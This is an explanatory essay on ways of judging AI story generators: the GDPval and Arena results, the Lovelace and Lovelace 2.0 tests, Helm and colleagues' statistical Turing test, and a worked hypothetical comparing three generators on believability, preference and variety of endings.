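There is some evidence on whether GDPval scores predict what people find useful. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few departments, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

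Expert grades and popular preference can also disagree about the same model. GPT-5.5 led OpenAI's GDPval table in April 2026, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it came seventh in one ranking on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Arena's voters compare models with each other rather than with a professional, so some of the difference may come from the opponents and tasks.

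### The Lovelace tests

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord and colleagues based their 2001 test on this objection. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out its three conditions. A machine *a*, designed by a person *h*, passes if:

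- *a* produces a work *o*;
- *a* can repeat the process that led to *o*, so the work is not the result of a hardware fault;
- *h*, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

Critics think no machine could pass, because anyone able to build one could, with enough time, also work out how it produced the work. Riedl extends this argument to systems that learn, since their designers could deduce which data led to the result.

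This argument looks weaker for large language models, because their developers cannot trace in detail why a model wrote one sentence rather than another. The verdict depends on what "explain" means, not on how good the work is. A current model might pass with a dull limerick if explaining requires that level of detail, while even a masterpiece would fail if a general account of training and prediction is enough. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) calls the test "rather abstract".

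Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the question of explanation. A round goes as follows:

1. An evaluator chooses a type of work, *t*, such as a story, and a set of requirements, *C*, in ordinary language.
2. A referee who knows that type of work well rejects the request if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The machine produces a work, *o*.
4. The evaluator decides whether *o* is a genuine example of *t* and meets every requirement in *C*.

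Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine is unlikely to find a finished story like that to copy. An evaluator who doubts the machine can also choose requirements it seems unlikely to meet, which restores some of the questioning that tests of finished work leave out.

To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and uses one more in each round until the machine fails. If evaluator *i* sees the first failure in round *n*ᵢ, and there are |*H*| evaluators, the machine's score is:

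score = Σ*n*ᵢ ÷ |*H*|

Suppose a machine faces three evaluators and first fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8, respectively. The formula gives a score of 6. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but this machine passed 3, 5 and 7, a mean of 5. Subtracting 1 corrects the score without changing the machines' ranking.

The procedure has no pass mark. Riedl accepts that it can never establish that a machine is intelligent, only that one machine got further than another.

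However, the number of requirements is a crude measure of difficulty. Writing a story without the letter "e" is much harder than writing one with a lighthouse, a dog, a storm and a letter, though it has one requirement instead of four. Riedl says researchers may need to measure how hard each set of requirements is. The evaluators must also invent requests, check the results and have a referee on hand, and *Creativity and Machine Learning* lists this heavy use of human labour as a drawback.

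Aesthetic merit doesn't count, which is a more serious limitation if the aim is to judge quality. The work only has to be as good as an unskilled person's, so a tedious story gets full marks if it includes everything on the list. The referee also excludes requests that an average person couldn't meet, so the test does little to distinguish between two machines that are both well above that level. In 2014 Riedl could say that no story generator would pass, but current language models can write stories like the one about the cat when asked.

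### Comparing whole bodies of work

A reader who compares one pair of stories can't tell whether the generator writes the same story every time. Suppose people end their lighthouse stories in ten ways, each equally often, and in one of them the keeper finds a lost brother again. A generator writes as well as people do but always uses that ending. A judge who sees only one of its stories has no reason to suspect it, because a person could easily have written it. Among 1,000 stories by people, about 100 will have that ending, while all 1,000 of the generator's will.

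In *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023) offer a way to measure such differences. They replace the human judge with the best available classifier and ask how much better it can do than guessing.

Their definition starts with two probability distributions, *f*₁ for human work and *f*₀ for the machine's. Each describes how likely its source is to produce any given text. If the machine wrote a share π of a mixed pile, the whole pile follows the distribution:

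*P* = π*f*₀ + (1 − π)*f*₁

A classifier *h* labels each text as human or machine. Its risk, *R*(*h*), is the average cost of its mistakes, which is simply its error rate if every mistake costs the same. Let *h*ᶜ be a classifier that guesses without reading, answering "machine" with probability π. Let *h*\* be the best classifier in a chosen set after a transformation *t* has reduced each text to something measurable, such as its ending. The machine is "τ-undetectable" if:

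1 − *R*(*h*\*) ÷ *R*(*h*ᶜ) ≤ τ

The condition means that the best classifier avoids at most a share τ of the mistakes that guessing would make. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing is wrong half the time. If the best classifier is wrong 45 percent of the time, the left side is 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.10. A machine passes this statistical Turing test if it meets the condition for a small τ, but Helm and colleagues do not say how small.

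The generator that ends every story with the lost brother fails badly. A classifier that labels every story with that ending as machine-made correctly labels all 1,000 of the generator's stories and mislabels 100 of the 1,000 human stories. Its error rate is 5 percent, so the left side is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90.

To do this, the classifier must have seen enough of the generator's stories to learn its habit, and *t* must record how stories end. A classifier given only the length of each story might miss the habit. Any result therefore depends on the features and classifiers the researchers choose, the kind of text, the share of machine work, the weight given to each type of mistake, and which people supply the human work. A program could match the paintings of a class learning to paint like the Impressionists and still be easy to distinguish from Monet.

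Helm and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3 and GPT-4, with 100 human and 100 machine texts of each of four kinds. For short stories, the best detector's score fell from 0.95 with GPT-3 to 0.63 with GPT-4, or from about 97.5 to 81.5 percent accuracy. The detector used an older model to measure how predictable the words were, without analyzing the plot. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now very old, and a different prompt might have made their texts harder to detect.

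A clear difference between two bodies of work may not reliably show who wrote a single text, especially when people wrote most of the texts. Helm and colleagues advised against using detectors on individual texts.

The method can reveal a lack of variety, which matters for any generator that will write many stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliance on AI made stories less diverse as a group. But the method measures how closely stories match human work, not how good they are. People write plenty of bad stories, so a generator would have to write just as many to match them perfectly, and would fail if it wrote only excellent ones.

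### Three rankings of the same systems

In a hypothetical test, three story generators called Alder, Birch and Cedar each write 1,000 stories about a lighthouse keeper. The organisers pair each story with one by a person. One reader says which story the person wrote, and another says which is better. An assistant then records how each story ends.

| Author | Picked as human | Preferred | Rescue | Reunion | Death | Departure | No change |
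|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | – | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Alder | 50% | 40% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Birch | 40% | 25% | 24% | 18% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Cedar | 30% | 65% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If there are equal numbers of human and machine stories and every mistake counts equally, the best possible classifier of endings scores half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of percentages. For Alder, the gaps are 15, 60, 15, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 120, so the score is 60 points, or 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Cedar and 0.06 for Birch.

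| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Preference | Cedar | Alder | Birch |
| Variety of endings | Birch | Cedar | Alder |

Alder writes ordinary, believable stories but nearly always ends with a reunion. Cedar's stories are polished, so readers enjoy them but often suspect a machine wrote them. Birch chooses endings much as people do but tells its stories badly. A comparison of sentence style could put Birch last, since readers can already distinguish its stories from human ones 60 percent of the time.

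A magazine with room for one story would do best with Cedar. A game studio that needs stories for 1,000 different villagers might prefer to use Birch and improve its prose, because players would soon notice that Alder keeps repeating the plot in which a villager finds a lost relative.
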